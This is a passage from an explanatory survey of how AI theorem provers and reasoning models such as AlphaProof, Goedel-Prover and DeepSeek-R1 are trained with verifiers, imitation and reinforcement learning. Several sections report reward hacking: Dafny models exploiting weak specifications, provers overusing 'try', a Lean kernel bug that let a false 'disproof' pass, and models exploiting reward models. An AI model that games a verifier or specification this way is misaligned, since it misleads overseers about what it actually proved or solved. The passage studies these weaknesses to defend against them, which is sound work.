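Formal proofs take people a long time to write. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has more than 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems. AlphaProof's developers extracted about 300,000 examples from Mathlib's proofs, each pairing a proof state with the next tactic. The tactics totaled about 5 million tokens, compared with 300 billion in the network's pretraining text.

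Library proofs also differ from the problems developers want their models to solve. Mathlib mostly develops abstract concepts, while competition problems need long arguments about simple objects. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) added Mathlib's proofs to their training data at one stage. Their model's score on university textbook problems rose from 13.3% to 15.6%, but its score on miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, fell from 56.6% to 54.1%.

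Problems without formal proofs are much easier to find than problems with them. A prover that learns from a checker needs only formal statements to practise on, so developers can translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean and have the model write the proofs.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Its training had four stages, followed by a fifth for especially hard problems. The paper measures computation in TPU days, where one TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

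1. In pretraining, the network learned from code and mathematical text. The developers had removed all Lean code.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the human tactics from Mathlib. This took about 10 TPU days.
3. A fine-tuned version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. This took about 100,000 TPU days.
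4. In the main reinforcement learning stage, AlphaProof searched for proofs of these statements and learned from the ones Lean accepted. This took about 80,000 TPU days.
5. When a problem resists search, AlphaProof practises on variants of it before trying again.

The translator's first answer was correct on only 60% of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). But a wrong translation is still a precise statement, so AlphaProof could learn from a valid proof of it. AlphaProof also spent half its attempts trying to disprove statements, so it could learn from false ones too. This eases the coverage problem, much as self-play does in Go.

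The program that assigned the statements favoured those that AlphaProof had settled on some attempts but not others, which are also the most useful kind for GRPO. Statements that AlphaProof had repeatedly failed to settle got a tenth of the usual weight, and those it had mastered got a thousandth.

AlphaProof's main training stage is a form of expert iteration. A tree search like AlphaZero's looks for proofs, and the network learns to predict the tactics in the proofs that the search finds, with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof discards failed attempts. A tenth of the training examples in this stage still came from Mathlib.

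### AlphaProof's scores

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on miniF2F, on 258 past IMO problems and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The scores after the main reinforcement learning stage were:

| Method | Computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
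| Practice on variants | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The paper shows the model's score after supervised fine-tuning alone only as the first point on a graph, without giving the number. Results on all three kinds of problem rise from that point during reinforcement learning. The final network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 search steps each, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the network's own suggestions considerably. But the paper reports no version trained without human proofs, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning needed the 10 TPU days of imitation to get started.

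For practice on variants, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of statements, including simpler versions, generalisations and possible intermediate steps of the target problem. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on them. This doesn't require a solution to every variant, as imitation would, because Lean can check an attempt at a statement that nobody has solved. The table does not compare the two methods with equal computation, since even the smaller amount of practice used 100 times as much as the 12-hour search.

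At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of training on each. These included the competition's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point below a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. For two of these problems, AlphaProof disproved at least 98% of the wrong candidates within ten minutes each.

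AlphaProof did much worse in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, than in algebra or number theory. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives final scores on IMO problems of 20.3% in combinatorics, 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where a third of its translations were correct. Poor practice material may have held the prover back, but combinatorics could also be harder to do in Lean.

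A proof can pass the check and still be hard to read. One sample proof in the supplement, for a Putnam problem about an integral, separately considers the case in which there are no real numbers. The kernel accepts this step because it is valid, even though it is pointless.

### Goedel-Prover: imitation with a checker as filter

Goedel-Prover reached its main results without a policy gradient or a tree search. It writes a whole proof at once, and Lin and colleagues trained it in rounds:

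1. An existing prover writes 16 proofs for each statement.
2. Lean checks them, and the developers keep one correct proof per solved statement, chosen at random.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on all the collected proofs turns a base model into a new prover.
4. The new prover writes the proofs for the next round, which starts again from the same base model.

After eight rounds, Goedel-Prover solved 57.6% of the miniF2F problems within 32 attempts. DeepSeek had trained the same base model with supervised fine-tuning, which reached 48.2%, and then with reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 50.0%. Filtered imitation beat reinforcement learning here, but the training data differed. The first round's proofs also came from DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained prover, so the imitation partly built on reinforcement learning.

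Adding statements raised the number solved more than adding rounds did. While the set of translated statements stayed at 882,000, two further rounds raised the number solved from about 426,000 to 443,000. When the set grew to 1.64 million, the number solved doubled to 888,000. Checking proofs also takes a lot of computation. Each full round produced about 28 million proofs, and checking them in Lean took ten hours on 8,000 processors, or about ten seconds of processor time per proof.

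Lin and colleagues then continued training the finished model with GRPO, or with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect proofs. On miniF2F, they report:

| Training | Solved within 32 attempts | Solved within 3,200 attempts | Uses of "try" per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | 57.5% | 62.7% | 1.50 |
| Then DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 10.89 |
| Then GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 5.16 |

The test has 244 problems, so GRPO helped the model solve about seven more problems at 32 attempts but only one more at 3,200. It mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Both methods made the model overuse the command "try", which runs a tactic and carries on even if the tactic fails. Lin and colleagues relate this to reward hacking, but the proofs are valid. The developers object that such proofs are long and slow to check, and that overusing "try" may weaken the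 model's reasoning.

### AI proofs in 2026

In early 2025, Goedel-Prover led the public ranking on PutnamBench, a collection of 644 Putnam problems in Lean, by solving seven. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that a later system, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved nearly 88%. AI now also writes formal proofs of major theorems. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Hales, it is 13 million lines long and took 11 days to write. Four days later, OpenAI announced a proof, along with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite when a force is added. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code.

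Developers have disclosed much less about how they trained these models than DeepMind did for AlphaProof. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), a blog post, identifies the Fermat prover only as an internal Anthropic model working on a platform called prove2.me. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a March slide deck, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated a compression library into Lean and proved it correct. Strong formal proofs may therefore no longer require training against a proof checker, although general models may have learned from other verifiers.

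The Fermat project also had a human proof to follow, a 1995 account of the original argument. The model used this text as a guide, and Lean checked whether each formal step was valid. A reference and a verifier can thus be used together even when the model's output does not copy the reference.

### Statements that do not match the theorem

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post of November 12, proposes four questions about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel accepts it. The post illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

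∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The statement looks right but is false, because ℕ in Lean includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile.

An error like this can make a capable prover look weak. Lin and colleagues show two translations of the claim that if log₁₀ x is negative, then x lies between 0 and 1. Their prover failed all 16 attempts at the first version and succeeded in 5 of 16 at the second. They attribute the difference to style, but the first version is false, so the prover could not have proved it. That version never requires x to be positive, and Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as that of its absolute value, which makes −0.5 a counterexample.

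Errors that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, because the proof then compiles. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. The flawed statement requires the sum of two primes minus the target to be zero, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. For a target of 20, the primes 3 and 3 pass because 6 − 20 counts as 0. Six kernels accepted the proof of this flawed statement.

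Such mismatches also occur without any intention to mislead. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project post. OpenAI never claimed that this code did. Checking a statement by hand can be a large task. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the post, the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem from them. This is good evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against errors that would make it easier to prove.

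Even when a formal statement is correct and its proof is valid, the accompanying written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not follow the argument in its paper. An AI translating a proof can replace a faulty step with a different one that compiles.

Misstated theorems matter less in training than in published results. AlphaProof could learn valid reasoning from a mistranslated problem, but a reader who relies on a misstated theorem believes something that nobody has proved.

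### Extra axioms

Lean allows a file to declare new axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. A prover could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then cite it. The usual safeguard is to list the axioms a proof depends on and allow only the three standard ones. This check also catches "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, because Lean lists it as an axiom the proof depends on. Lean's comparator tool takes a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir.

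AlphaProof's developers added an axiom to its training environment so that the search could switch from proving a statement to disproving it. The axiom derives any statement from its own negation. With unrestricted use of it, a model could "prove" any statement it had disproved. The developers restricted access to the axiom and ran every finished proof through a separate check that allowed only the standard axioms.

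### The kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid but passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When a definition nested one type inside another, the kernel could drop certain unused parameters before checking them. An ill-formed parameter could then lead to a proof of "False", which implies every other statement.

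Nanoda did check those parameters, but an older version had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short example of the problem.

A prover that found such a bug during training could earn full reward on every statement, true or false. Only code that sends definitions directly to the kernel could trigger this bug, so a developer could lower the risk by restricting what the model may submit. But De Moura argues that the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions, because an attacker can get around such restrictions.

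*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) questions the value of a second checker. Paulson, who works on a different proof assistant, knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful, but a prover optimised against both can still exploit a separate flaw in each.

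Lean has since added more checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the software that compiles and runs it.

### Programs that satisfy a weak specification

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A developer writes a specification of what a program must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every input. Tan trained open models on Dafny with GRPO, using tasks derived from a collection of programming problems. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

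Tan then examined the successful programs and found that many exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem. In a made-up example, the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The verifier's proof is correct, but the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

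This freedom makes verified programming more vulnerable than ordinary theorem proving. A theorem prover receives a fixed statement and writes only the proof, while a Dafny model also writes the program to be verified. Any gap in the specification allows more programs, and reinforcement learning favours the ones the model can verify most often.

Tan classified the exploits and removed tasks with vulnerable or incomplete specifications. On the remaining tasks, training raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. The lower final score does not measure how much of the original 58.1% came from exploits, because the second experiment used different tasks and let the model revise its programs after reading the verifier's feedback.

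## DeepSeek-R1: rewarding correct final answers, and copying the results

Most mathematics problems are written in ordinary language, without a formal statement that a proof checker could use. Comparing only the final answer with an answer key works for far more problems, though it leaves the reasoning unchecked. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of check to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives scores after every stage of training and explains where the reference outputs came from, which makes R1 the best-documented language model trained with both answer checking and imitation.

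### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without demonstrations

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without SFT. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each. It trained the model with GRPO, using 32 questions per update and 16 attempts at each question.

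Each attempt could earn two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on the final result. A program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran submitted code on a set of tests. The format reward depended only on whether the model had used the markers correctly. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check for correctness.

DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming contest problems whose official tests were not public, so it created its own tests. It had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. It then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, which reduces false rejections. From the rest, it selected tests that exposed known incorrect solutions, which reduces false acceptances.

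DeepSeek didn't start with human solutions because they are expensive to collect in large numbers, and copying them could limit a model to the ways people reason. Human solutions also often leave out reflection and checking, much as the shortest paths in Wei and Kim's graph left out the way back from a dead end. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs, and retraining the reward models takes more computation.

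The main test was AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American high-school competition. During 10,400 training updates, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy improved most on harder problems. In the MATH collection, it rose from about 55% to 90% on the most difficult of five levels, while on the easier levels it reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there.

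The model's reasoning also grew longer, although neither reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Part of the final score therefore came from the higher limit.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, warns against treating these words as a record of how the model solves problems. He points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that training also rewards the tangents and dead ends in a correct answer, so the reward is not direct evidence that a particular "wait" helped.

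Kambhampati also stresses that the method needed a starting model with good coverage. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts include at least one success about 93% of the time. In DeepSeek's early experiments, smaller models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their answers grew longer but became repetitive. Size was not the only factor, since similar training brought Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version tuned to follow instructions.

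Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random parameters, R1-Zero began with a network already trained to predict a large amount of human text. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained many worked solutions and that they helped the model produce plausible attempts. R1-Zero therefore avoided demonstrations only in post-training. Whether the reinforcement learning created new abilities or made existing ones more reliable is a separate question.

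### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its training had also made it worse at following instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys requirements such as a given format, it scored 46.6, compared with 58.6 for the base model. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand questions. DeepSeek kept readable ones with correct answers, and human annotators and another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote them in a conversational style. SFT on this "cold-start" data turned V3-Base into a model called Dev1.
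2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks turned Dev1 into Dev2. It used rule-based rewards and an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Dev2 wrote several solutions to each of a larger set of questions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. SFT on the combined data, again starting from V3-Base, produced Dev3.
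4. A final round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1. It combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores, among others. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge open-ended answers.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
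|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL from the base model | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT of the base model on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | RL from Dev1 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL from Dev3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

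Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, which had scored 15.6% on AIME, and a few thousand examples raised its accuracy by 43 points. The first two rows show that Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 25 points higher on instruction-following. Because Dev1 didn't start from R1-Zero, the lower AIME score doesn't show that imitation damaged the model's mathematics. DeepSeek attributes it to the small size of the cold-start data. Dev1 also did better than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench.

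Dev3 supports this explanation. It also learned by SFT from the same base model, but from far more examples, and it matched R1-Zero on AIME. The solutions it copied came from Dev2, which was no better at AIME than R1-Zero, so a stronger teacher is unlikely to explain Dev3's score. Dev3 scored four points higher than Dev2. That difference is only about one problem out of 30, but copying can improve on a teacher when a check has removed the teacher's failures. Comparing Dev1 with Dev3 doesn't isolate the effect of data size, because their examples also differed in style and in the tasks they covered.

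Reinforcement learning raised Dev1's AIME score by 15 points and barely changed its instruction-following, but it did not fully restore its performance in mathematics. The resulting model, Dev2, recovered only about half of the difference on CNMO, and the finished R1 still scored nine points below R1-Zero there. R1 was also four points behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The causes are unclear. R1's shorter training may have contributed (about 80 hours on 512 chips, compared with 198 hours for R1-Zero), as may the requirement to write readably in one language. When DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model, mathematics scores held steady but coding scores fell slightly.

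These scores could be too high if the base model was trained on some of the test problems. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that shared exact wording with the tests, but says this method misses paraphrases. R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which appeared after the model was trained.

### Why copying worked better for small models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller open models by SFT alone. It compared this with reinforcement learning on one of them, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates on mathematics, code and science questions, the model scored 47.0% on AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% after imitating the 800,000 examples. Imitation also produced higher scores on LiveCodeBench (57.2% versus 40.2%) and GPQA Diamond (62.1% versus 55.0%).

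This result is compatible with R1-Zero's success because the solutions that the small model copied came from reinforcement learning. The larger model had found good solutions by trial and error, and a check had removed wrong solutions. SFT then trained the small model on solutions it would rarely, if ever, have written itself. The comparison is therefore between applying reinforcement learning to the small model and applying it to a large model, then training the small one to imitate the large one's successes.

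The form of the solutions may have helped too. In one published example, the model stops partway through a calculation because the result looks too simple, rechecks its steps and then continues. A student model that copies such text practices checking and correcting its work, which it would not do by copying a polished human solution. This fits Wei and Kim's theorem that imitation can teach a policy to recover from wrong turns if the references include them. DeepSeek did not test how much the form of the solutions contributed.

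The advantage of imitation depends on someone having already trained a teacher. A developer who downloads R1's outputs pays none of what DeepSeek spent to make R1. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1, and producing the SFT data took another 5,000. At the rental prices DeepSeek assumes, this cost $294,000 in total. The base model cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

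All of the distilled models scored below R1's 79.8% on AIME, including one with 70 billion parameters, which scored 70.0%. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to these models after SFT, but expected that it could improve them substantially. It concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

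### Where DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning

For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated supervised data and used only a few hundred reinforcement learning updates. The final stage of R1's training had 1,700 updates, and the reward models for general tasks were used only in the last 400. In a longer run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, which DeepSeek identifies as reward hacking.

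Even this brief training had a large effect on some tests. The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6. The evidence is weaker than for mathematics because language models supplied both the training signal and the test scores, and those models could share preferences that people do not have. DeepSeek-V3 chose the preferred answers in the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness model, and a version of GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval answers.

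A reliable check can also be too slow. Tests can check software repairs, but running them takes so long that DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a much smaller improvement than in mathematics.

DeepSeek also tried to give the model more detailed feedback. One attempt used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define what counts as a step and to judge whether a step was right, and the model learned to exploit the scores. Another attempt, modeled on AlphaZero, used tree search to find better solutions for the network to learn from. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, so DeepSeek had to limit the search, which could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also had difficulty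 training the network that estimated how promising a partial solution was, which the search depended on. AlphaProof succeeded with a similar search in Lean, where the checker shows exactly what remains to be proved after every step.

### Training recipes in 2026

The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* credits R1 with making SFT followed by reinforcement learning the dominant way to train reasoning models. Most technical reports from 2026 describe the same order, but many also describe distillation at a later stage.

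*EmbodyAgent* (2026) illustrates why imitation usually comes before reinforcement learning. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model to carry out manipulation tasks in a simulator. The base model failed in all 100 test situations because it never produced output in a valid format, so reinforcement learning would probably have had no successes to reward. After imitating 1,475 outputs from a teacher model, it succeeded in 14. Then 64 rounds of reinforcement learning on task success raised that to 84.

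Reference outputs increasingly come from models already trained against a verifier. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful solutions from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data. *GLM-5* (2026) also used reinforcement learning and filtering to improve its SFT examples, and kept some that contained mistakes. It excluded the mistaken passages from the loss so that the model could learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

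Developers then choose the reward according to what they can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) trained its coding model only against programmatic checks, which avoided the errors of a reward model. This was possible because every question in its reinforcement learning data had such a check. *Rufus-Air* (2026) covers more kinds of task and orders its training stages by how easily a model could exploit the reward, with mathematical reasoning and code early and human preferences last. For mathematics and other reasoning, it removed questions that the model almost always or never solved. *GLM-5* instead used questions that the previous model rarely or never solved, as long as a stronger model, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could solve them.

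For general conversation, *GLM-5* combined fixed rules with two kinds of learned reward. Although its training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, it also used answers by human experts as examples of style to imitate, because training only on model-written answers tended to make the text wordy and formulaic.

Training on one goal after another can weaken skills from earlier stages. *GLM-5* addresses this with on-policy distillation as a last step. The model answers a question, and an earlier version of itself, saved at the end of a previous stage, acts as the teacher. Each token then receives the advantage

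advantage = log(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is ln 2, or about +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39. Unlike in GRPO, each token has its own advantage, and one answer per question is enough.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) relies more on distillation. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO. It then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten specialists into a single model, replacing the previous model's single stage of reinforcement learning across all areas. At each token, the training compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which is more stable than comparing them only for the token the student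 wrote. The verifiers train the specialists and affect the final model through the specialists' probabilities. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, the Chinese company Moonshot followed a similar plan for its Kimi K3 model, with nine specialists.

Other developers use distillation at different points in training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model trained with SFT, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning with rewards from verifiers, reward models and task success. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) tests whether distillation can add office skills without harming general abilities. A fresh copy of the original model learns by on-policy distillation from a specialist trained beforehand. Both models are the same size, so the purpose is to preserve existing abilities rather than to shrink the model.

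### What the reports leave out

These recipes show what developers found workable, but give little evidence about how much each stage contributed. *Rufus-Air* says that its order of stages worked but may not be the best. Its developers did not run any one set of tests at every stage, so they do not attribute score changes to a single stage. The sections of *DeepSeek-V4* that describe the switch to distillation do not compare its results with those of the stage it replaced. Comparing finished models does not solve the problem either. As Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, two open reasoning models may differ at once in their training signals, reasoning style and the computation they use to answer.

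The origin of the reference outputs can also be uncertain. In January 2025, media reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, according to Scientific American, but it did not publish the training data with the paper. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's pretraining data included web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI models. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying but thought other laboratories' replications showed that it was not needed to explain R1's performance.

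Kimi K3 faced a similar suspicion in 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model nearly matched leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in cybersecurity and mathematics. Distillation could explain this pattern, but so could uneven training data.

Even when a developer openly uses a teacher, the teacher's own training may be secret. *EmbodyAgent* used a black-box teacher, whose outputs are visible but whose internal workings are not. The 14 successes after SFT count as a result of imitation, but the teacher may have learned the relevant skills from a verifier.

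## Controlled comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A controlled comparison trains copies of one base model by SFT and by RL on the same tasks, then tests both. The two copies may still receive different information. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), both methods used the same 47,000 mathematics problems, but the SFT model learned to imitate full solutions from a stronger model, while the RL model, trained with GRPO, learned only from checks of its final answers. DeepSeek's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, in which imitation produced better results, had a similar imbalance.

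Most of these studies test the models both on questions like those in training and on out-of-distribution questions, which differ from the training questions in some chosen way. A model that has only learned habits suited to its training questions does well on the first kind and badly on the second.

### A card game and a navigation task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In one, a card game, the model receives four playing cards and must write an expression that uses each card's number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. For a king, a 2, a 4 and an 8, a correct answer in training is 10 + 2 + 4 + 8. In the test that answer is wrong because the king counts as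 13, and a correct answer is 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real city streets. It learns to turn by compass direction, such as "northeast", but is tested on relative directions, such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and one with images.

Every model first went through an initial SFT stage. One copy then continued with SFT on expert answers, and another trained with PPO on the checker's verdicts, using the same amount of computation. Under the changed rules, the scores were:

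| Test | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores count solved hands, and the navigation scores count correct single steps. The damage from SFT is clearer than the benefit from RL, which still left about 85% of the hands unsolved. RL helped more when only the appearance changed. For a model trained on black suits and tested on red ones, RL raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. For a model trained on routes in New York and tested on 18 routes around the world, RL raised the number of completed routes from 3 to 14, while SFT lowered it to 2.

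The RL models also practised revising their answers, which most of the SFT models did not. After failing a hand, a model received the checker's description of the error and could try again, up to five times. The test counted a hand as solved if any attempt succeeded. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts but kept the computation the same, RL with a single attempt improved the changed-rule score by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten attempts. Much of the gain therefore depended on practice at revising answers. To test whether SFT lacked only this practice, they used it to train a model on sequences that included errors and the checker's messages. The model still lost accuracy under the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself was the problem, rather than its data.

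RL in the card game still required an initial stage of SFT, and every run without it failed. The base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could not extract an equation, so there was nothing to reward. The initial SFT taught the model to answer in a format the checker could read. Too much SFT was also harmful. RL could not restore the performance of a navigation model whose per-step accuracy under the new rule had already dropped below 1%.

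*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports a similar contrast on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts, where models trained with RL avoided copying combinations that were common in training.

### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the text card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. As SFT continued, success under changed instructions usually rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero.

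They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the rules because every training prompt stated the same ones. They tested this with a "fake" Sokoban in which the prompt gave new names for the moves but the grader accepted only the old names. The Qwen model solved 93% of the fake puzzles, close to its 98% on ordinary ones, but none of the puzzles that required the new names. It could still solve Sokoban, but it ignored the instructions. When training used random words as names for the moves, both models solved between 84% and 92% of puzzles with names not seen in training.

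Varying the prompts did much less for the test that Chu and colleagues had used. There, the content of the demonstrations made the difference:

| Training | Qwen, face cards as 11, 12, 13 | Llama, face cards as 11, 12, 13 | Qwen, five cards | Llama, five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 7% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning | 86% | 86% | 26% | 18% |
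| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 89% | 89% | 29% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 80% | 76% | 22% | 37% |

A model trained only on finished equations gets no practice in working out a hand that contains a 13. Training on written reasoning teaches it how to search for an equation, and the same search works with new numbers.

These results refute the view that SFT cannot transfer, but they still relied on verification. The reasoning came from a model already trained with RL on the same game, and a filter had removed its wrong answers. The RL baseline in Sokoban was also weak. Its reward was 1 only for the expert's move, so an equally good move counted as a mistake, and the Llama model solved just 43% of the puzzles it had trained on. The Sokoban comparison is between two ways of learning from reference moves, and it provides little evidence about learning from a true verifier.

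### Training length and the quality of solutions

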